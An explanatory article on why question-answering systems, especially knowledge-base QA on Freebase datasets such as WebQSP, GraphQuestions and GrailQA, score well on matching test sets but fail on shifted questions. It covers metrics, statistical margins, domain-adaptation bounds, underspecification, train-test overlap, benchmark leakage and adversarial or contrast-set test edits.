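# Why question-answering systems that pass matching benchmarks fail on shifted questions and scarce data, and what the remedies achieve

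## Question answering, knowledge bases and matching test sets

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Developers train most such systems on questions paired with correct answers, then score them on questions held back from training. The training and test questions usually come from the same collection. A system can do well on that test but much worse on questions from elsewhere, such as another website or a part of a database that the training questions did not cover.

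### Where the answer comes from

In reading comprehension, the system receives a passage together with the question. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) introduced SQuAD, a dataset of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a run of words from the paragraph. One paragraph describes precipitation as condensed water vapour "that falls under gravity". For the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" the answer is "gravity". A system has to find that phrase and then work out that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place.

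In open-domain question answering, the system gets the same question about precipitation with a large collection of documents, such as all of Wikipedia, instead of a single passage. It has to find a useful passage before it can read one. This search makes the task harder, but Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that it is more lenient in one way, because the answer often occurs in several documents and the system can miss some of them and still find it.

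Knowledge-base question answering, or KBQA, finds answers in a knowledge base instead of documents. A knowledge base is a database that stores facts as triples of entity, relation and entity, so no sentence has to state the answer. Yih, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, work through the question "who voiced meg on family guy?". The search starts at the entity Meg Griffin, follows relations to the people who have played her, and keeps only those who voiced her in the series Family Guy.

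A knowledge base has two layers: the facts, and a schema, or ontology, that defines which classes of thing exist and which relations can connect them. If C is the set of classes, R the relations, E the entities and L the literals, such as numbers and dates, then the schema is a subset of C × R × C, and the facts are a subset of E × R × (C ∪ E ∪ L). A schema item is a relation or a class. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the GrailQA dataset, also treats query functions such as "count" or "at least" as schema items.

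Much of the difficulty comes from the schema. Freebase, the general knowledge base used in most of this research, has about 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Gu, Pahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Base Question Answering*, report that its schema has more than 8,000 items, compared with a few dozen in an ordinary relational database. A training set of a few thousand questions will leave out most of those items.

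### From a question to a query

Most KBQA systems first translate the question into a logical form, a formal query that expresses the question's meaning, and then run the query to get the answer. Researchers write logical forms in several notations. SPARQL is a query language that databases of triples can execute directly, and S-expressions are a more compact notation built from nested brackets. Here is an S-expression from GrailQA:

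`(AND Theater (AND (GE capacity 10000) (JOIN staged_here (JOIN producer Bob_Boyett))))`

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

1. `(JOIN producer Bob_Boyett)` returns everything that Bob Boyett produced.
2. `(JOIN staged_here ...)` takes those productions and returns the venues that staged any of them.
3. `(GE capacity 10000)` separately returns everything with a capacity greater than or equal to 10,000.
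4. The inner `AND` keeps whatever appears in both of the last two sets.
5. `AND Theater` keeps only the members of the class Theater.

Read aloud, the whole thing is: which theatres hold at least 10,000 people and have staged something that Bob Boyett produced?

For example, a toy knowledge base contains four invented venues, all of which have staged a Boyett production. Northside Theatre holds 12,000 people, Harbour Theatre 10,500 and Mill Theatre 1,500. The Dome, a sports arena, holds 15,000. Steps 1 and 2 return all four venues. The capacity condition then removes Mill Theatre and the class condition removes the Dome, so the answer is the set {Northside, Harbour}.

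The schema items in this query are the relations `producer`, `staged_here` and `capacity`, the class `Theater` and the function `GE`. Bob Boyett is an entity and 10,000 is a literal, so neither is a schema item. The same question about a different producer would contain no new schema items.

Before any of this can run, the system has to match the names in the question to entries in the knowledge base, a step called entity linking. This step easily goes wrong. For "What is the belief of Mo?", the linker that Gu and colleagues used for GrailQA picked the state of Missouri, the most popular entity with that short name, when the question was about the Mo religion. Some later work avoids this difficulty by assuming that the correct entities are already known. *KBQA-R1* (2025) gives them to a language model along with the question, so its scores leave out the linking errors that a system given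 only the question would make. The model then builds the query one action at a time, looking at what the knowledge base returns before choosing the next action.

### Why the test questions match the training questions

A benchmark is a dataset with fixed sets of training and test questions and an agreed way of scoring. To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly sampled 536 of the 10,000 top-ranked English Wikipedia articles and split them into paragraphs. They randomly assigned 80% of the articles to training, 10% to development (for tuning a system) and 10% to the final test. Paid crowdworkers then wrote up to five questions on each paragraph.

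The same kind of worker wrote all of SQuAD's questions, following the same instructions on the same kind of article, and the articles were split at random between the training and test sets. The test is therefore i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), meaning that its questions are new draws from the distribution that produced the training questions. Strictly, the independent draws are articles, because questions on the same paragraph tend to resemble each other. Splitting by article keeps these similar questions in the same set.

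Drawing training and test questions from the same source is the default throughout machine learning. It takes only one round of data collection, gives every research group the same benchmark, and produces a score that clearly estimates how the system would do on more questions from that source. Gu and colleagues found that most KBQA datasets had followed this practice by making the test set a random subset of all the data.

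Some researchers doubt that testing on questions that match the training data suits large knowledge bases. Relations combine in so many ways that no training set can cover the questions people might ask. A developer could keep adding users' failed questions to the training data, but users would still meet failures in every round.

It is also unclear what the "true" distribution of questions would be, and search logs don't settle it. In *On Generating Characteristic-rich Question Sets for QA Evaluation*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2016) argue that search engines shape what people type, because users learn that hard questions get poor results and mostly ask easy ones. A test set split at random from such a log would therefore contain mostly easy questions, even if users also want answers to harder ones.

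### When the match breaks

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A test designed to include such a difference is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Here, x is the input (the question, plus the passage if there is one) and y is the answer. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution of x and y changes.

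Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the right answer to any given input stays the same. It occurs when a system trained on crowdworkers' questions about Wikipedia is given doctors' questions about medical records. In knowledge base question answering (KBQA), it occurs when questions concern a part of Freebase that the training set doesn't cover.

In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. Dates make up 8.9% of the answers in SQuAD's development set, but they might make up half the answers in a history quiz. This change alone can raise or lower a model's score. The simple statistical model that Rajpurkar and colleagues trained had an F1 score (defined below) of 72.1% on dates and 31.2% on verb phrases, so it would have scored higher on a test made up mostly of dates.

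Concept shift changes p(y|x), the relation between question and answer. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model trained before 2023 and asked "Which team does Messi play for?" may still answer Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. KBQA is partly protected from this. Yih and colleagues point out that new facts in the knowledge base might change the answer to "Who does Chris Hemsworth have a baby with?" without changing the correct query. A system that has learned to produce the query therefore needs no retraining, as long as someone keeps the facts up to date.

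Real shifts are rarely this pure, and they do particular damage when a system relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) describe one such shortcut in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*. If a question asks for a date and the passage contains only one, a system can return that date without any reasoning.

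### How systems use labelled examples

Most current systems start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With in-context learning, the user puts some labelled examples, such as a few questions with their correct queries, in the prompt before the new question, and the weights stay the same.

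The choice between fine-tuning and in-context learning depends largely on how many examples there are. The 2026 survey of foundation models reports an evaluation in which fine-tuned models did better when training data was sufficient and in-context learning did better when it was scarce, though results varied a good deal between models and tasks.

"Few-shot" loosely means having between a handful and some hundreds of labelled examples from the target task. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues use it for a tenth of a training set, or about 300 questions. "Zero-shot" is more confusing because it has two meanings, and the GrailQA paper uses both. One is applying a system to a new dataset without any labelled examples from that dataset, which is better called the no-example setting. The other refers to GrailQA test questions that involve at least one schema item not seen in training. A system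 trained on 44,337 GrailQA questions can therefore still be tested on zero-shot questions in the second sense.

### F1 and the two exact matches

Precision is the share of the returned answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system returned. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system answers the theatre question but leaves out the capacity condition. On the toy knowledge base it returns Northside, Harbour and Mill, but the correct set is Northside and Harbour. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8.

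Exact match can be measured on queries or on answers, with no partial credit in either case. Logical-form exact match is the share of questions whose predicted query is equivalent to the reference query. Answer exact match is the share whose predicted set of answers equals the reference set. In the toy example, a system that wrote "more than 10,000" (`GT`) where the reference has "at least 10,000" (`GE`) would have the wrong query but still return the right theatres, because no venue holds exactly 10,000.

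| Predicted query | Answers returned | Logical-form exact match | Answer exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | Northside, Harbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `GT` in place of `GE` | Northside, Harbour | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Capacity condition missing | Northside, Harbour, Mill | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Rajpurkar and colleagues apply the same ideas to text answers. Exact match requires the whole answer to agree with one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles, and F1 measures the overlap in words. If the reference is "monsoon trough" and someone answers "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match is 0 and F1 is about 0.67. Such mismatches explain most of the gap between the human scores on SQuAD, 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1.

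Papers use "EM" for different exact-match measures. In the GrailQA paper, it means logical-form exact match, which tests whether two queries have the same graph structure. Other papers use it for exact match of the answer set, which Yih and colleagues call "accuracy". Equivalent queries return equal answers, but different queries can also return equal answers, so answer exact match can never be lower than logical-form exact match for the same output. Comparing one paper's answer score with another's logical-form score therefore favours the system with the answer score.

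Whether EM compares answers or queries also affects how to read a gap between EM and F1. *GAPD* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training KBQA agents, reports 60.0 EM and 70.2 F1 on GrailQA for the general-purpose model GLM-5 when it works from a prompt alone. If EM compares answers, the ten-point gap is partial credit for answer sets that omit correct answers or include wrong ones. If EM compares queries, some of the gap may come from fully correct answers produced by queries that differ from the reference.

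### WebQSP, GraphQuestions and GrailQA

Three datasets dominate the KBQA studies in later sections, and all three rest on Freebase.

WebQSP has the most natural questions. It derives from WebQuestions, an earlier dataset that was built by starting with "Where was Barack Obama born?" and following Google's search suggestions to further questions. Yih and colleagues wrote SPARQL queries for 4,737 of the 5,810 questions in WebQuestions. They set the rest aside, some because the question was unclear ("where did romans go?") and some because Freebase was not a suitable source for the answer. The new labels were useful because, in a sample of 50 questions, only 66% of the original crowdsourced answers were completely correct. WebQSP keeps the original random split, with 3,098 questions for training and 1,639 for testing, so it is an i.i.d. test. Most of its questions are simple and involve a single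 relation.

GraphQuestions, which papers also call GraphQ or GraphQA, was built in the opposite direction, from queries to questions. Su and colleagues had a program generate queries from Freebase, discarded those that seemed too unusual for anyone to ask, and paid people to phrase the rest as questions. One generated query looks for people who died of lung cancer before 1960 and had a parent who died of it too. They obtained 5,166 questions from 500 queries by varying the wording and the names of the entities. They divided the dataset evenly and kept all phrasings of a query in the same half; *SPARQA* (2020) gives the halves as 2,558 training and 2,608 test questions. No test question shares a query with a training question, so a system cannot succeed by recognising a paraphrase. Su and colleagues acknowledge that generated questions may not follow the distribution of what users want to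 know.

GrailQA extends that method to 64,331 questions across 86 subject domains, with paraphrases from 6,685 crowdworkers. Graduate students first judged whether a real user might ask each generated query, and 86.5% passed. A typical question is "Which tropical cyclone has affected Palau and part of Hong Kong?" (Typhoon Sanba). GrailQA's test set includes questions like those in training, questions that combine schema items from training in new ways, and questions that use schema items absent from training.

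Freebase is no longer in use, and its last version dates from August 2015. *Fine-tuned LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less* (2023) reports that benchmarks built on it still dominated KBQA research in 2023, chiefly because their data was better than the Wikidata alternatives. Sun and colleagues were still reporting results on the same three datasets in May 2026. Because the facts in Freebase no longer change, none of the three can test for a concept shift like Messi's transfer. They can test only for shifts in the wording of the questions and in the schema items and combinations that the queries use.

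## What theory says about a score on matching test data

A test score is an estimate from a sample. If a system answers 90% of its test questions correctly, another sample from the same source would give a slightly different figure, and statistics can put a firm limit on that difference. There is no comparable limit for questions from a different source without assumptions about how the two sources relate.

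### The margin of error

Suppose the n test questions are independent draws from one distribution, and each scores 1 if the system answers it correctly and 0 if not. The average of these scores is the test accuracy. The true accuracy is what the average would be over endlessly many questions from that distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) state in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how often the two differ by ε or more. For scores between 0 and 1 it becomes:

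Pr(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To get a 95% margin of error, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε.

1. 2 exp(−2nε²) = 0.05
2. 2nε² = ln(2/0.05) = ln 40 ≈ 3.69
3. ε = √(3.69 / 2n)

With 13,000 questions, ε = √(3.69 / 26,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points either way. With WebQSP's 1,639 test questions, the margin is 3.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The formula doesn't depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a keyword matcher and a large language model. It also works for average F1, because each question's F1 lies between 0 and 1.

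The developers must have finalized the system before they looked at the test questions. A training score fails this condition because training picks the system that fits those questions. A public test set that many groups have used for years partly fails it. If someone chooses 1,000 systems in advance and reports the best, the margin that covers all of them at once is 2.0 points instead of 1.2. The margin can grow further if each new system builds on earlier test results. The damage may be small in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes a replication in which newer models that did better on the old test set also did better on a new one.

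The uncertainty in a test score depends on whether the questions are independent. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the standard error (a measure of sampling noise) can be over three times larger once the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. In SQuAD, the independent draws are articles, and the test set has only about 50. With n = 50, the Hoeffding margin for accuracy averaged over articles is 19 points. This is a worst case because it allows for a system that gets every question right on some articles and every question wrong on others.

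Small differences between systems' scores can be noise even on an ideal i.i.d. test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Questions from another source

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an i.i.d. test as a contract about a system's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Because the contract covers only aggregate performance, a system could fail every question of a type that makes up 2% of that distribution and lose only two points.

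The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover questions from outside the training distribution. Suppose 30% of users' questions are of a kind the test never sampled, and the system answers 90% of the rest correctly. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63% (0.7 × 0.9) to 93% (0.63 + 0.3), depending on how many of the untested kind it gets right.

Saying more requires some measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Ben-David and colleagues proved a classic result of this kind for yes/no classifiers. An example in KBQA would be a classifier that decides whether a given relation fits a given question. The classifier learns from a source domain, and people then use it in a target domain. Let H be the set of rules that the training method can choose from. Leaving aside a correction for finite samples, every rule h in H satisfies:

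target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

**Source error** is the share of source questions that h gets wrong. An i.i.d. test estimates it well.

**The divergence term, ½d,** measures how much the rate of disagreement between two rules in H can differ between the two domains. If two rules disagree on 5% of film questions and 65% of medical questions, the difference for that pair is 0.6. The divergence term is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. It is defined using only the questions, so it doesn't require correct answers.

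**The joint error, λ,** is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves. It is large when the same question has different right answers in the two domains, as in concept shift, or when no rule in H is flexible enough to handle both domains.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint rule. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h\*'s source and target errors.

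If the source error is 0.10, the divergence term is 0.6 and λ is 0.02, the target error is at most 0.72. This guarantees an accuracy of only 28%, even if the actual accuracy is 88%. The divergence term is often even larger. For example, medical questions contain words that film questions don't, so a simple rule can sort almost all of the questions by domain. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that when rules can separate the domains perfectly, the divergence takes its maximum value and the bound is vacuous because it permits an error of 100%.

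The correction for finite samples can be even worse. Ben-David and colleagues tried their theory on Amazon product reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 word features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews for each type of product. With 5,000 reviews, the correction in their theorem is about 9.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the correction below 1 would take more than 700,000 reviews for each type of product. The researchers acknowledge that they had far too little data for meaningful numerical bounds.

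Another problem is that estimating λ requires labelled target questions, and anyone with enough of those can measure the target error directly. The theory still helped rank the domains. The more easily a classifier could tell two types of product apart, the worse a system trained on one type did on the other.

More recent bounds give useful numbers by adding an assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg note that bounding error under distribution shift is "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". They train a second classifier, a "critic", to agree with the original on the source and disagree with it as much as possible on the target. They assume that the true answers are at least as favourable to the original as the critic is. On 11 image benchmarks, one version of their bound held for 98.9% of the shifts they tried, leaving out systems trained to make the two domains look alike, and was on average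 about 15 points from the true error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by not pushing the critic to disagree where the domains overlap.

### A shortcut that scores 90%

One shortcut, described earlier, is to return the only date in a passage when the question asks for one. Suppose 80% of the training passages contain one date and 20% contain two. A "date picker" ignores the question and returns a date from the passage, choosing at random if there are two. On questions like those in training, it is right 80% + (20% × ½) = 90% of the time. A "reader" understands the questions but gets a random 10% of them wrong. Users then bring passages from another source, where every passage has two dates.

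| System | One-date passages | Two-date passages | Matching test | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date picker | 100% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Reader | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

On 13,000 matching questions, each system would very probably score between 88.8% and 91.2%. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, because their true accuracies on that source are equal. A hundred questions from the other source would be enough to distinguish them, because the margin of error would be about 14 points and the systems are 40 points apart there.

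A tester could also catch the date picker by splitting the matching test by the number of dates in each passage, but would first have to suspect that cue. If every training passage had only one date, the date picker would score 100% on the matching test, and no such split would expose it. Researchers have found real shortcuts in reading comprehension, partly by editing test questions to remove the cue.

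### Equal scores, different systems

Relying on a shortcut cue sometimes gives a system its best score on matching (i.i.d.) test data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so a system could do better on matching photographs by using the ink. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and repeated training should reproduce it.

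They argue that underspecification is also a common problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on i.i.d. test data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but in the standard model infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and under 5% with the second. Which pair a fitting program returns depends on arbitrary details such as where it starts.

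Neural networks with similar scores on matching data can also differ widely on shifted data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on matching data was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the models on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of BERT and found that the random choices made in pretraining also affected the results.

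The same effect appears in a newer model. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a speech language model six times, changing only the random seed. The word error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training source, and by 8.57 points on another collection. The run that scored best on the held-out recordings scored worst on the other collection. Neither experiment involved question answering, but both used the same method of adapting a pretrained model to a labelled dataset.

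Retraining with new seeds therefore helps to diagnose a drop on shifted questions. If every run falls by about the same amount, the training data probably reward the wrong behaviour. If the size of the drop varies widely between runs, some models already do better on the shifted questions than others with equally good i.i.d. scores, and the developer needs a different test to find them.

### Few examples, many relations

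*Testing for Overfitting* (2023) calls supervised learning "severely underdetermined", because a finite set of labelled examples has to pick out one function from a huge space. The problem gets worse as examples become scarcer. If a million candidate rules are each wrong on 10% of questions from the training source, the chance that a given rule fits n independent examples perfectly is 0.9ⁿ. About 349,000 rules still fit after 10 examples, about 27 after 100, and almost certainly none after 200. More data from the same source can therefore rule out these rules, but it can't rule out a shortcut that is always right on that source.

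Real models have far more freedom than this. The version of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues pretrained has 340 million parameters, or more than 7,000 for each of GrailQA's 44,337 training questions. They note that a learning problem is inherently underspecified when there are more parameters than data points.

Large knowledge bases also make it hard for training data to cover every useful combination of schema items. Freebase's 8,000 or more schema items form about 32 million pairs. Most pairs are useless because they combine unrelated things, such as a theatre's capacity and a drug's side effects. But if even 1% made sense, there would be 320,000 useful pairs, seven times the number of GrailQA training questions. Questions with three or more schema items allow many more combinations.

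If no training question uses a relation, the labelled data don't directly constrain how the system handles it. If the training questions use two relations but never together, the system can learn what each one means, but the data don't show that it can combine them. GrailQA's test set covers both cases, but a random split rarely tests either, because most relations and combinations in its test questions also appear in its training questions.

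### What the theory leaves open

None of this predicts a particular drop in score. The domain-adaptation bound is an upper limit on error, so a system can do at least as well on the new questions even when the bound is vacuous. The count of surviving rules doesn't predict a particular drop either, because training doesn't choose among them at random. D'Amour and colleagues found only a weak relationship between BERT's accuracy on two language tasks and its reliance on gender stereotypes, so an accurate model didn't need that shortcut.

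Pretraining may also supply what the task's own training set lacks. A language model pretrained on text about drugs and side effects may connect a question about side effects to a relation with that name without having seen a labelled example of it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested the general idea on a small scale. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about cities, such as the distance between two of them, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the OOD test mixed the two.

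Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. In a separate version of the experiment, giving the models each city's true coordinates throughout training raised accuracy on these questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. A good internal map of the world could therefore make up for the missing examples, but scores on the matching test didn't show which models had one. The median score on that test was 89%, and models that failed on the mixed questions scored as well as those that succeeded.

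## Overlap audits and edited test questions

A system that just picks out a date and one that reads the passage can both score 90% on a matching test, so the score alone doesn't show which one a developer has built. Researchers can learn more from a benchmark by sorting its test questions by how closely each resembles the training data, or by editing the questions and checking whether the system still answers correctly.

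### Repeated questions in random splits

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) sorted the test questions of three open-domain datasets. Natural Questions comes from a search engine, TriviaQA comes from trivia websites, and WebQuestions is the source of WebQSP. All three have random splits and no exact duplicate questions.

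The audit covered two kinds of overlap. A test question has answer overlap if a training question has the same answer, which a program can check. It has question overlap if a training question with the same answer is also a paraphrase of it. Programs are unreliable at spotting paraphrases, so three experts checked 1,000 test questions from each dataset by hand, reading up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each one.

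Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also appeared in the training set, and between 28% and 34% had a paraphrase in the training set. In a sample of 100 paraphrase pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" appeared in training as "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

Lewis and colleagues then scored several systems separately on each group. These are exact-match percentages on Natural Questions:

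| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

FiD retrieves 100 passages from Wikipedia before it answers. T5-11B and BART are language models that answer from their weights alone. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer, so it can't produce an answer that isn't in the training data.

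The evidence that BART memorised is strong. It got almost nothing right when the answer was new, and a program that only looks up training answers matched its total score. When each group is weighted by its share of the test set, repeated questions account for about 86% of BART's correct answers and about 46% of FiD's.

FiD's fall from 71.3% to 34.5% is harder to interpret because the groups also differ in other ways. Lewis and colleagues expected common answers, such as countries and public figures, to be rarer among the questions with no overlap. A fact that several people ask about may also appear on more Wikipedia pages, so FiD might find it easily without having seen the training question. Overlap shows that a system could have memorised an answer. Proving that it did would take another experiment, such as retraining the system without the paraphrases in its training set and checking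 whether accuracy falls.

Overlap also doesn't make the overall score wrong for questions from the same source. If people keep entering the same questions into a search engine, a system that has memorized the answers is useful. But FiD's overall score of 51.4% is a poor estimate of how it would do on questions nobody has asked before.

WebQSP has probably inherited many of these paraphrases along with the WebQuestions split, whereas the way GraphQuestions was divided rules them out.

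### Test questions in pretraining data

Lewis and colleagues could search the training sets because they had access to them, but outsiders usually can't inspect a language model's pretraining text, which may include a benchmark's test questions.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a way to detect such leaks from a model's output. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, including any options or passage, along with the reference answer, and none of this was in the prompt.

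The researchers tested four publicly available models that had not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, which contains multiple-choice science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. No model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA or 3.3% of DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset. These figures are lower bounds, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it, and DROP's long passages are harder to recite.

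The paper also rescores each model with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last of the four models. The other three lose between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is harsh because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question without having seen it.

On OpenBookQA, for example, the correction cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. But only 14.6% of the questions had not leaked, so the model answered about 97% of those correctly. It may have been able to answer such questions anyway, or it may have seen them too without the method detecting it, and the scores can't be used to tell which.

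In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) controlled what a model had seen to measure how exposure affects its score. Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four values to choose from. The right value depended on a private table that the task didn't reveal, so a model that had never seen the table could only guess. Singh fine-tuned one copy of a model on the table entries for half of the tasks and a second copy on the entries for the other half, then tested both copies on all the tasks.

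On tasks whose entries a copy had not been trained on, accuracy was about 25%, the level of chance. On tasks whose entries it had been trained on, accuracy was between 28% and 36%, depending on the model and the programming language. Each copy had been trained on each of its entries 64 times and still got most of those tasks wrong, although Singh also ran the copies with the effect of fine-tuning reduced to less than half strength. Finding an entry in the training data therefore does not establish that it raised the score. These gains may differ in size for pretraining, or for questions that a model can work out for itself.

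The gain persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, so a developer can't rely on deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions can remain after those copies are deleted.

### Distracting sentences in SQuAD passages

Overlap audits compare different questions, which may differ in difficulty. Editing a question or its passage avoids this problem, because the experimenter can compare a system's answers before and after the change. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, edited each SQuAD passage by adding a final sentence that resembled an answer to the question but wasn't one. The question and its correct answer stayed the same.

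Their main method, AddSent, has four steps. One of their examples starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
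3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tests the remaining versions on the system and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder method, AddOneSent, picks a version at random without testing any on the system.

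Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddOneSent on 16 published systems, using 1,000 SQuAD questions. The systems' average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4% with AddSent and to 46.6% with AddOneSent. Human F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% and 89.2%, respectively. Much of the human drop with AddSent came from ordinary mistakes, because AddSent takes the worst result from up to five attempts.

The added sentence caused the systems' errors, since nothing else had changed. In the four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from that sentence. These systems had trouble distinguishing a sentence that answered the question from one that only shared many words with it.

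It is less clear how often this weakness would matter in practice, because Wikipedia paragraphs don't normally end with an irrelevant statement modelled on the reader's question. Another of their methods, AddAny, is even less natural, as it searches for a string of ten words, usually gibberish, that confuses a particular system. It cut the average F1 of four systems to 6.7%. But the strings were partly specific to the systems they targeted. One set reduced its target's F1 to 4.8%, while the other three systems still scored between 46% and 61%.

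Later systems did much better. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, complained that researchers were still citing the 2017 results as if they described current technology, and collected newer figures:

| System | Year | Original F1 | AddSent F1 | AddOneSent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

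Pretraining, which BERT and XLNet had and the 2017 systems lacked, probably explains much of the improvement. The weakness had shrunk by 2019, but XLNet's score still fell 12 points on AddOneSent, compared with about three for people.

### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts edited test examples slightly so that the correct answer usually changed. A contrast set is a group of such edits to one example. The edits leave most of the original wording in place, along with any shortcut cues in it.

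One of their examples comes from MATRES, a dataset about the order of events. In the original sentence, Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so she was picked first. The experts changed "once" to "before", which reverses the order of events. In another version, they kept "once" but moved that clause to the front of the sentence, which doesn't change the order of events.

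These three versions expose different shortcuts. A system that assumes astronauts are always picked first gets the "before" version wrong, while one that assumes events happen in the order the text mentions them gets the original wrong. Each would still get the other two versions right. Gardner and colleagues therefore also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a system gets the original and every edited version right.

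They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong system of the time on each. Four of the datasets test reading comprehension:

| Dataset | What it tests | Original score | Edited score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Working out who or what a phrase refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
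| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

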